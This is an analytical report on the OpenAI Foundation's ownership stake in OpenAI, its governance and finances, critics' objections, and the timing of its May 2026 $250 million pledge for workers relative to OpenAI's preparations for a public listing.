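# How the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million pledge to workers was received as OpenAI prepared to go public

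## How a nonprofit came to own a quarter of OpenAI (2015 to 2025)

On 27 May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million to "Economic Futures in the Age of AI", a programme to help workers and economies through disruption from artificial intelligence. Nearly all of the Foundation's assets are OpenAI stock, so its money for displaced workers depends on the success of a company whose products may displace them. The pledge came a week after reports that OpenAI was about to file to go public.

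In this report, "the Foundation" means the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and "OpenAI" means OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit business that builds and sells the AI models. How the Foundation came to own about a quarter of OpenAI, and what it can do with that stake, explains much of the later argument about the pledge.

### From laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, based in California and incorporated in Delaware. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. In a letter defending its later plans to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had thought a public charity would be the most effective way to pursue that mission.

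In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to scale up its research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has controlled the subsidiary ever since. Outside investors accepted a cap on their returns, and profit above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

In 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended that arrangement by removing the nonprofit from oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who under OpenAI's mission are all of humanity. Civil-rights groups, labour advocates and other nonprofits formed a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, to argue that assets built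 up for public benefit should stay with the public. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the coalition has more than 60 member organisations.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan. Under a revised plan, the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder in a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In its statement on the revised plan, OpenAI also invited applications for the first part of a $50 million grant programme for community organisations. Economic opportunity was one of the programme's themes, so the nonprofit had already begun work in this area on a small scale before the pledge.

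The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI removed the cap on returns. Every shareholder now owns the same type of ordinary stock, which gains or loses value with the company. OpenAI said it needed a structure that would let it raise capital and keep talented staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

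### What Delaware and California required

Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to examine the terms. OpenAI had to accept a list of conditions, most of them about control and safety, before Jennings agreed not to object. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company has the same mission as the Foundation, and on questions of safety and security its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to halt the release of a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

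The California Attorney General (2025) set out similar terms in a memorandum that OpenAI signed on 27 October, which shows the legal basis of control more clearly. The Foundation controls the company for as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N common stock, and only the Foundation's own board can decide to give those shares up. While it holds them, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, to sell material assets or (with some exceptions for acquisitions) to create new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation's control therefore does not depend on the size of its 26% stake. This suggests that it could sell a good part of its ordinary stock to pay for grants and still appoint the board, provided it kept the Class N shares.

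Both states also wanted some separation between the two boards. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI had a year to make one more director a member of the Foundation's board only. That would still leave a large overlap, which critics have emphasized.

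The financial conditions are more limited. California's agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research, AI models and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. But neither the memorandum nor Jennings's published list of conditions requires the Foundation to give away a certain amount each year or protects its percentage of the company when OpenAI issues new shares.

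### The stake and the right to more

At closing the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI, and OpenAI put the value of that stake at about $130 billion. Dividing one by the other gives the value of the whole company:

$130 billion ÷ 0.26 = $500 billion

Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the restructuring and committed the Foundation to spending $25 billion on health and "AI resilience" (practical protection against the risks of AI). He gave no timetable and did not list help for workers as an area for this spending.

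The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a contractual right to obtain shares later at a price fixed in advance. It will get shares from the warrant only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in the autumn of 2040. The further the price is above that threshold, the more new shares the Foundation will get.

OpenAI's description fits the usual way of settling a warrant in stock. If the warrant covers N shares at a set price K, and the market price at expiry is P, the holder receives shares worth the gain, N × (P − K), or N × (P − K) ÷ P shares. The holder gets no shares if P equals K, and half of N if P is twice K. OpenAI gives neither N nor K in *Our structure*, so readers can't calculate the size of the "significant additional equity" from it.

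A tenfold rise in the share price from October 2025 implies a company worth about $5 trillion, if the number of shares stays the same. But OpenAI keeps issuing stock to raise money, which can increase the company's total value without increasing the share price, so $5 trillion is the minimum. Taylor called the condition a "valuation milestone", which obscures the difference between the company's value and its share price.

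The first official accounting became public more than a year later, when *The New York Times* obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025 and reported on it on 1 December 2026, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to about $26.8 billion more in shares, $167 billion in all. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

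The jump occurred because, in October 2025, the nonprofit's loosely defined claim on future profits became ordinary shares, which accountants can price. The nonprofit did not receive a comparable sum of cash. The return for the previous year, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, describes a very small charity with one employee, $14.1 million in cash, $7.6 million in grants over the year and $4,433 in donations. This charity already controlled OpenAI, but its balance sheet has zeros on the lines for investments, so its interest in the business had no visible value there.

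The $26.8 billion in rights is presumably the warrant. If so, about a sixth of the headline figure is an estimate of the present value of a chance to receive shares, and the published terms rule out receiving any before 2040. The $140.2 billion is a better guide to what the Foundation could spend on workers in 2026, though it consists of stock with no public market.

### Whether the March 2026 funding round shrank the stake

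The 26% figure dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has since sold many new shares. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), dated 27 February, announced $110 billion of new investment at a "pre-money" valuation of $730 billion, meaning the company's value before the new cash comes in. The round closed at the end of March with $122 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The $852 billion valuation includes the new money, as it is the sum of $730 billion and $122 billion.

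When a company sells new shares, everyone who does not buy ends up with a smaller fraction of it. If the Foundation still had 26% just before the round, and neither bought nor sold, its fraction afterwards would be:

26% × (730 ÷ 852) = 22.3%

The stake is worth about $190 billion both before and after the new investment (26% of $730 billion, or 22.3% of $852 billion), because the company's value rises as the foundation's percentage falls. This is fairly close to the only official figure, from February, when OpenAI said the round had raised the stake's value to "over $180 billion" but gave no percentage. A stake of exactly $180 billion would be 24.7% of the company before the new money and 21.1% after it, which would allow for a little dilution between October and February in addition to the dilution from the round.

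However, $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed to invest depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If OpenAI has not yet issued the shares for that part, the Foundation's stake would for now be closer to 23%. A range of 21% to 23% therefore seems a fair estimate for the spring of 2026, unless the Foundation has some contractual protection that OpenAI did not mention.

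A different figure has circulated online. The anonymous *Leaked Cap Table* (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 25.8% after the round, worth $220 billion. Circlo traces the spreadsheet behind such figures to a post on X by the investor Sheel Mohnot, and reports that somebody seems to have assembled it from public filings and secondary-market information. The figure is doubtful because the table's percentages for the Foundation and Microsoft (26.79%) are almost exactly those OpenAI gave for October 2025, and the $122 billion of new stock should have diluted both stakes. The compiler probably multiplied the old percentages by the new valuation.

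The OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI at the time of the restructuring, but its stake was probably closer to a little over a fifth around the time of the pledge.

### How shares become grants

A training programme needs cash, not OpenAI stock, to pay its teachers, so the Foundation has to turn part of its wealth into cash before it can make such a grant. It has four obvious ways to do this.

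The Foundation's simplest option is to sell shares. With a stake of $180 billion, raising $250 million means selling about one share in every 720. The full $25 billion commitment would take roughly 14% of the stake at the same price. Each sale gives up the future growth of the shares sold, which is the main argument for selling slowly if one expects OpenAI's value to keep rising, though the same argument could justify never selling.

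OpenAI can pay a dividend, but because all shareholders own the same type of stock, it would have to pay everyone in proportion. For the Foundation to receive $250 million, the company would need to distribute about $960 million if the Foundation held 26%, and more than $1.1 billion if it held 22%. OpenAI could not easily afford this. The Deep Dive (2026), describing audited accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron, reports an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. With losses that large, OpenAI would be paying the dividend with money it had just raised from other shareholders.

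The Foundation can borrow against its shares, which gives it cash at once and lets it keep the stock. But it must eventually repay the loan with interest, most likely by selling shares. If OpenAI's value dropped in the meantime, the lender could demand more security or repayment while the shares were down.

OpenAI can also give the Foundation money. It would not have to pay other shareholders at the same time, but they would bear most of the gift's cost because they own most of the company. California's memorandum guarantees the Foundation free support in the form of personnel, technology and operational help, but does not mention cash.

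It is harder to establish which of these the Foundation has used. It has plainly found cash somewhere, since it awarded about $41 million in grants during 2025, nearly three times what it had in the bank that January. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief of 4 December 2026, reports that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the preceding eight months and had already paid out several hundred million dollars. Neither Taylor's announcement nor *Our structure* explains how the Foundation turns its stake into cash. Taylor wrote only that the nonprofit would use its equity stake to fund its philanthropic work, which could mean a sale, a loan or a dividend.

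Selling is harder than the arithmetic suggests because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange. A handful of very large investors, some of which had chips or cloud services to sell to OpenAI, negotiated the $730 billion valuation for one transaction. A charity that wants to sell later has to find its own buyer, and private companies usually restrict who may buy. The buyer sees less information than an investor in a listed company would, and has to wonder why the shareholder that appoints the board is selling. All this tends to lower the price. It would not prevent a $250 million sale in a company that has just raised $122 billion, but it matters much more for sums on the scale of the $25 billion.

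An initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, would remove most of these obstacles. The shares would have a price every trading day and many possible buyers, and OpenAI would publish regular accounts. Lenders would also find the shares easier to accept as security. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI said it had submitted a confidential draft registration for an IPO to the US securities regulator but had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

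The Foundation could not sell its whole stake immediately after a listing. Existing shareholders normally agree not to sell for some months after an IPO, and US securities rules limit how quickly a controlling shareholder can sell on the open market. The value of the stake would also rise and fall daily with the share price. If the price halved, a grant budget that looked modest against $180 billion would be twice as large relative to the stake.

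### Why no law sets a minimum for its giving

US law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company. Congress has long suspected private foundations of hoarding, and requires them to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. They also generally may not own more than 20% of a business's voting stock. A public charity is usually a church, school or hospital, or an organization supported by many donors or by government. It has no general minimum payout.

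Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so its board decides how fast it spends, and it is exempt from the rule that private foundations distribute about 5% of their assets each year. If that rule applied to all $167 billion of its assets, the Foundation would have to distribute about $8.4 billion a year, or about $7 billion if only its shares counted. Its grants for 2025 came to roughly 0.025% of its year-end assets, though that comparison is a little unfair because it had held the shares for only two months.

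After the restructuring, some commentators speculated that the nonprofit had become a private foundation without saying so. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper from UCLA's law school, Ellen Aprill argues that it still qualifies as a public charity. A charity can qualify if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. On its 2024 tax return, OpenAI's nonprofit counted $7.7 million in public contributions out of $8.9 million in total support from 2020 to 2024, or 86.75%, a calculation that excluded the billions in the company.

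This test affects how the Foundation might choose to raise cash. On the tax form, dividends count towards total support but not public support, so adding a single $250 million dividend to the 2020–2024 figures would cut public support from 87% of the total to about 3%. A cash gift of the same size from OpenAI would lower the percentage nearly as much, unless the Foundation could exclude it as an unusual grant, because money from any one large donor counts as public only up to 2% of total support. Gains from selling stock count towards neither figure, so a sale would leave the percentage unchanged. The rules have exceptions and fallback tests, and the Foundation may have other ways to qualify. But if it wants to remain free of the 5% rule, selling stock looks like the safest way to raise this much money, which gives it a direct interest in having a market where it can sell.

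## Doubts about the Foundation, and its $1 billion promise (October 2025 to March 2026)

People who run other charities already had doubts about the Foundation four months before it pledged money to workers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported them at length on 22 January 2026, in an article that covered the overlapping boards, the lack of a minimum payout, and the subpoenas OpenAI had sent to several nonprofits that had criticised the company.

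### Who decides, and how much

Orson Aguilar, who heads the nonprofit LatinoProsperity and helps lead the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Judith Bell, chief impact officer of the San Francisco Foundation, said the Foundation and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". Catherine Bracy, founder of the nonprofit TechEquity, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" and said it would be one whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion.

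Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, told the Chronicle that the OpenAI Foundation's first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money". His own foundation makes grants to help low-income workers in California get ahead. A bigger budget would partly answer Howard's complaint, but a pledge of any size would leave Bracy's unanswered, because it is about the people who control the budget.

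Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, also found it hard to see how directors who sit on both boards could oversee themselves (Ebrahim, 2026). He had noticed too that the mission statement in the nonprofit's tax return for 2024 no longer included the word "safely". But he was wrong to infer from the 26% stake that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control, because that control rests on its Class N shares, not on the size of its stake. If anything, this makes the overlap more important, because whether the Foundation uses its legal power to restrain OpenAI depends on directors who nearly all have a duty to the company as well.

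OpenAI presents the close connection as an advantage. Taylor argued in October 2025 that as the company succeeds, the nonprofit's stake gains value and the nonprofit can give more away. That is a reasonable answer to Howard, provided the Foundation spends the gains.

A fall in OpenAI's value would also shrink the Foundation's assets. Eyes on OpenAI therefore planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble burst. One argument against diversifying, at least for money meant for workers, is that OpenAI's shares should be worth most if AI succeeds commercially, which is also when AI is likely to displace the most people. The stake therefore works a little like insurance. But a competitor's products could displace workers while OpenAI's shares fell, or a crash in AI valuations could itself cause layoffs, and the Foundation would then have less to give when workers needed it most.

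### The Californian insurers

Bell compared OpenAI with the nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies in California in the 1990s. Their charitable assets went to new foundations with their own boards. She concluded from the fights over those conversions that such assets belong to the public and need independent governance.

In an early case, regulators required Health Net to transfer 80% of its equity to a new health foundation when it converted in 1992. According to Ebrahim, the foundation then had majority control. In a larger case, California approved Blue Cross of California's conversion in 1993 without requiring it to hand over any charitable assets, according to Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013). A year later the regulator decided that this had failed to protect those assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million, the regulator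 refused, and after negotiations Blue Cross gave up all of its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion, in cash and shares. The proceeds funded two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

The Blue Cross case is useful to OpenAI's critics because it shows that a state can approve a deal, reconsider it and recover over thirty times the first offer. Eyes on OpenAI asked for something similar on 6 May 2026, three weeks before the pledge. It cited new evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and urged California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with the company and to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any IPO, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

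The comparison is weaker on the size of the stake, because a nonprofit insurer has no shareholders before it converts, whereas OpenAI had been selling investors a share of its future profits since 2019. The gap between Health Net's 80% and OpenAI's 26% therefore doesn't show by itself that the Foundation got too little. The Foundation is also far bigger in dollars than any foundation the insurers produced. The USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *Health Philanthropy* put the combined assets of all such health foundations in the United States at $13 billion, a tenth of the Foundation's stake at the restructuring (before adjusting for inflation).

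The insurers' foundations also had the simpler job of giving money away. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to do that and also keep OpenAI to its mission. If it became fully separate and gave up its Class N shares, no charity would control the company. An independent board that kept those shares would avoid this problem, and people who want one tend to cite Denmark as an example.

### The Danish model

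The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and funds research and health programmes from its holdings. Some observers cite it as a precedent for OpenAI's structure. Critics told the Chronicle that, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it has a fully independent board and established transparency practices, and makes large, predictable grants.

The description "fully independent" was out of date by then. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 14 November that its shareholders had elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, to chair the company too. The company's profile of him lists him as not independent. The foundation had also overhauled the company's board that year and removed the company's chief executive. Still, sharing a chair is much less overlap than sharing seven of eight directors, as OpenAI and its foundation do, and the Danish foundation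 manages its grants separately from its businesses.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's finances are better evidence for the coalition. Over ten years, about half of its holding company's results came from dividends from the Novo companies and half from other investments, according to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. The holding company's assets still fell 34% in 2025, from €142 billion to €93 billion, as the drugmaker's share price dropped, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled* (2026). But the foundation awarded a record 11.8 billion Danish kroner that year, or about $1.8 billion. Diversifying seems to have protected its giving better than its balance sheet, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has nearly all its assets in one loss-making company.

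### Subpoenas to critics

The subpoenas came out of OpenAI's legal fight with Musk, a co-founder and early donor who was suing for $134 billion and challenging the restructuring. OpenAI demanded several nonprofits' internal communications about their organising and funding, and looked for links to Musk. The San Francisco Foundation, where Bell works, received one of the subpoenas.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said a sheriff had served him with a subpoena at home, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI wanted his communications with California lawmakers about SB 53, a state AI transparency law that Encode had helped draft. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which had questioned the restructuring in an open letter, received a nearly identical demand that covered journalists and former OpenAI employees.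 He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if it had asked.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said serving papers through a sheriff was standard procedure. Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, said the company wanted to know who funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes in rival companies. The groups denied any link to Musk. Some of OpenAI's suspicions rested on weak evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that one clue was that the chair of CANI, a critical group, lived in a house belonging to a company called Tesla Place, LLC, though the elderly owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

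It is normal in a lawsuit to ask whether an opponent is secretly funding a campaign against you, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed a campaigner's messages to legislators about a bill. On this point, the critics' charge of intimidation is at least plausible. The charge had some support inside the company. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

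Robert Ross, who called the subpoenas "distressing", used to run the California Endowment and had helped to lead the conversion that created it. In 2025 he and the labour organiser Dolores Huerta served on a temporary commission that advised OpenAI on its philanthropy. He told the Chronicle that the company was going through an "epic struggle between mission and profit". The commission recommended a $50 million community fund, more transparency and a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial interests. OpenAI set up the fund, but the separation is harder to see because the boards of the Foundation and the company have almost the same members.

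### What the Foundation had given

The nonprofit gave little in grants before the restructuring. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned that tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI is pursuing its charitable purpose, because that depends largely on whether its products serve humanity.

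In December 2025 the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 organisations through the People-First AI Fund, which the commission had recommended. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) noted that this was the largest outside philanthropic commitment OpenAI had made. The round, which Howard found embarrassing, was a tiny part of the Foundation's $130 billion stake.

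The grants averaged about $195,000, a large sum for the recipients, since only nonprofits with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million could apply. Applicants had to propose work on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity, but recipients could spend the money however they liked. About one in fourteen of the roughly 3,000 applicants succeeded. Outside advisers reviewed the applications, and the board made the final choice. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) found journalism organisations and dance companies among the winners, and few groups that specialise in technology. A youth orchestra organisation in Pittsburgh got $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget, after proposing to look into an app that would bookmark a conductor's comments in rehearsal recordings. Some of this work could help people adapt to AI, but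 the grants were not a programme for workers who lose their jobs.

The round offers one test of whether the Foundation uses grants to quiet its critics. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI and was due to receive $450,000. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for US charities, and that the application was fairly light. PICO stayed in the coalition and kept pressing for more grants. This is good evidence that the Foundation did not insist on silence or exclude its opponents. It doesn't show whether other grantees are now withholding criticism in the hope of a second grant, which they would be unlikely to admit.

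### The "grantwashing" charge

The sharpest criticism of OpenAI's giving that winter concerned a much smaller programme, run by the company rather than the Foundation. On 1 December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. It was then facing lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for suicides and delusions.

In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025), J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University and Avriel Epps of the University of California, Riverside, called this "grantwashing", meaning giving a token sum to research that is bound to fail because the company withholds what researchers need. They objected first that the grants were small, at $5,000 to $100,000 each. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, so OpenAI's entire budget for the grants would have paid for about three of that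 size. They also wanted OpenAI to share records of how people use its products, which they said would help science more than the money. Finally, they argued that company funding damages the researchers who take it. In their own work, grieving families had refused to talk to scientists funded by the firms the families blamed.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports that the grants still drew more than 1,000 applications. It also says that a panel of internal researchers and experts would choose the winners, and that the results should be able to inform OpenAI's own safety work, which lends some support to the complaint about independence.

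The charge does not fully apply to the Foundation, because a small unrestricted grant to a community group doesn't risk misleading anyone the way a small study can. The point about data applies better, since a company that sells AI to employers knows things about how AI is changing work that no outside economist can see. Matias and Epps wanted AI firms to commit 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, so that the funding would grow with the company.

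### From $25 billion to $1 billion

The $25 billion commitment of October 2025 still had no timetable three months later, when OpenAI declined to give the Chronicle one. Without a deadline, the Foundation could take decades to spend the money and still keep its promise.

On 24 March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. That is about 25 times the December grants, but 0.6% of its stake in OpenAI, which OpenAI had valued at over $180 billion a month earlier. By comparison, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's awards for 2025 came to about 1.7% of its holding company's assets at the end of that year. At $1 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation would take 25 years to meet its $25 billion commitment, and longer if some of the money goes to jobs and community programmes, which the $1 billion also covers but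 the original commitment did not.

Taylor's "next year" runs to about March 2027, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) and The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* shortened it to the calendar year.

The four categories were at very different stages:

| Category | Plans in March 2026 | Head |
|---|---|---|
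| Life sciences and curing diseases | Alzheimer's research, open health data, underfunded diseases with high death rates | Jacob Trefethen |
| AI resilience | AI's effects on children, biosecurity, safety of AI models | Wojciech Zaremba |
| Community programmes | The last grants from the People-First AI Fund, then more support for community groups | None named |
| Jobs and economic impact | Talks with unions, economists, small businesses and others; details "in the coming weeks" | None named |

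The Foundation had now made jobs a main area of spending, but there was no programme, budget or person in charge. It gave the details nine weeks later, in its pledge of 27 May.

Three of the five appointees came from OpenAI, which critics who doubted the Foundation's independence could cite. Zaremba co-founded the company, Anna Makanju had been its vice president of global impact and would now help charities use AI, and Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early member. Trefethen came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants, and the new finance chief, Robert Kaiden, had worked at Deloitte and Twitter. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director.

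### How a health and science announcement became a jobs story

Thalia Beaty covered the announcement for the Associated Press in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026), whose full headline also quoted the aim of ensuring that AI "benefits all of humanity". She put life science and health research first, then said the Foundation would try to mitigate some of AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. This was a fair summary. Bloomberg Law led with biological threats and the life sciences, and The Next Web pointed out that the Foundation had not named any jobs programme.

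Fortune republished Beaty's article the next morning under a headline that described the $1 billion as a pledge "to mitigate some of the jobs that it thinks AI will destroy" (Beaty, 2026). Whoever wrote the headline seems to have shortened a phrase about mitigating effects on jobs, so that it now says the Foundation will mitigate the jobs themselves. The headline also assigned the full $1 billion to one of four categories, the one with the least behind it, and attributed to the Foundation a forecast it had not made. Taylor had written only that AI would change the nature of work and bring "challenges as well as opportunities".

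Readers who saw only Fortune's headline would have expected $1 billion for displaced workers, four times what the Foundation announced for them in May.

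## Listing plans and layoffs in the spring of 2026

When the Foundation announced its pledge to workers on 27 May, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. US employers attributed a record number of job cuts to AI that month. Either fact could make a reader wonder about the pledge's timing, which the dates help a little to explain. The layoffs need a closer look because employers have their own reasons for naming AI.

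### From the Musk verdict to OpenAI's filing

On 18 May a federal jury in Oakland, California, found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI. Musk had put $38 million into the organisation in its first years and accused Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to decide after a three-week trial. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

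Because the verdict was about a deadline, the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. The verdict still removed a large obstacle to a listing. Musk wanted the court to oust Altman and reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, and few investors would buy shares in a company whose structure a judge might soon undo.

Two days later, on 20 May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was preparing to go public, and other news organisations followed within hours. In *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing*, Shetti and Biswas (2026) wrote for Reuters that OpenAI would file confidentially in the coming weeks and hoped to list as early as September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as the banks and put the expected debut in the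 autumn. Each report relied on one unnamed person. OpenAI told Bloomberg only that it regularly evaluates "a range of strategic options".

A company that files confidentially sends a draft of its prospectus, on a form called the S-1, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff read it and ask for changes before investors see it. The company must publish the document before it starts marketing the shares, but until then it can cancel the listing without revealing its accounts.

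The Foundation made its pledge on 27 May, exactly a week after these reports. On 1 June Anthropic (2026), OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the Claude models, announced that it had submitted its own confidential draft that day. OpenAI followed on 8 June with a few sentences, OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It had "recently submitted" a draft, expected the news to leak, and had not decided on timing. It added that a listing "may be a while", because some things it wanted to do would be easier as a private company. (In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, as Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported.)

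Some accounts date OpenAI's filing to 22 May. That date probably comes from Bloomberg's source, who had said that OpenAI might file "as soon as Friday", 22 May, but that the timing was uncertain. OpenAI has not confirmed the date. It is unclear whether the SEC had the draft when the Foundation made its pledge, but people who followed business news already knew that a filing was coming.

The timing is about as consistent with coincidence as with planning. In March the Foundation had promised details of its work on jobs "in the coming weeks", so it was due to announce something that spring regardless of OpenAI's listing plans. But OpenAI's leaders had known for months that a listing was likely. Altman had called it the "most likely path" the previous autumn, according to AP's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

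On 8 June, at about the time OpenAI disclosed its filing, its chief executive, Altman, published a separate statement of the company's aims, in which he wrote that it was "working to ensure the gains are widely shared". The week before, he had visited Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of each big AI company. By June at the latest, then, Altman had both the listing and the sharing of AI's gains in mind. That makes it reasonable to suspect that the Foundation timed its pledge to help the listing, though it doesn't show that it did.

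### What public hostility can cost shareholders

OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030, Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*. That is almost five times the $122 billion it had just raised in its record funding round. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told the AP that OpenAI has few places other than the public markets to look for that much capital. In April, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, called the public markets "much bigger than the private markets".

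If the share price is lower, OpenAI has to sell more of the company to raise the same sum. Anything that makes investors nervous therefore costs the existing owners money, including the Foundation, which is one of the largest.

Public hostility to AI can affect companies' share prices by leading to new laws. On 1 June, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Sanders proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the shares in the big AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed both proposals among the things investors should watch, and noted that the Democrats, who might soon retake Congress, were listening to growing populist discontent over AI.

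A rough calculation shows how much a small change in the political mood could matter. Suppose investors put the chance that a law like Sanders's takes half of OpenAI at p. At the $852 billion valuation, the expected loss to the existing shareholders is:

p × 0.5 × $852 billion

Each percentage point of p is then worth about $4.3 billion, or 17 times the pledge. Investors don't reason this neatly, and nobody has shown that $250 million in grants would change a Senate vote. But with that much at stake, shareholders might welcome a pledge with even a slight chance of improving public opinion, especially as the money comes out of the Foundation's share of the company and not theirs.

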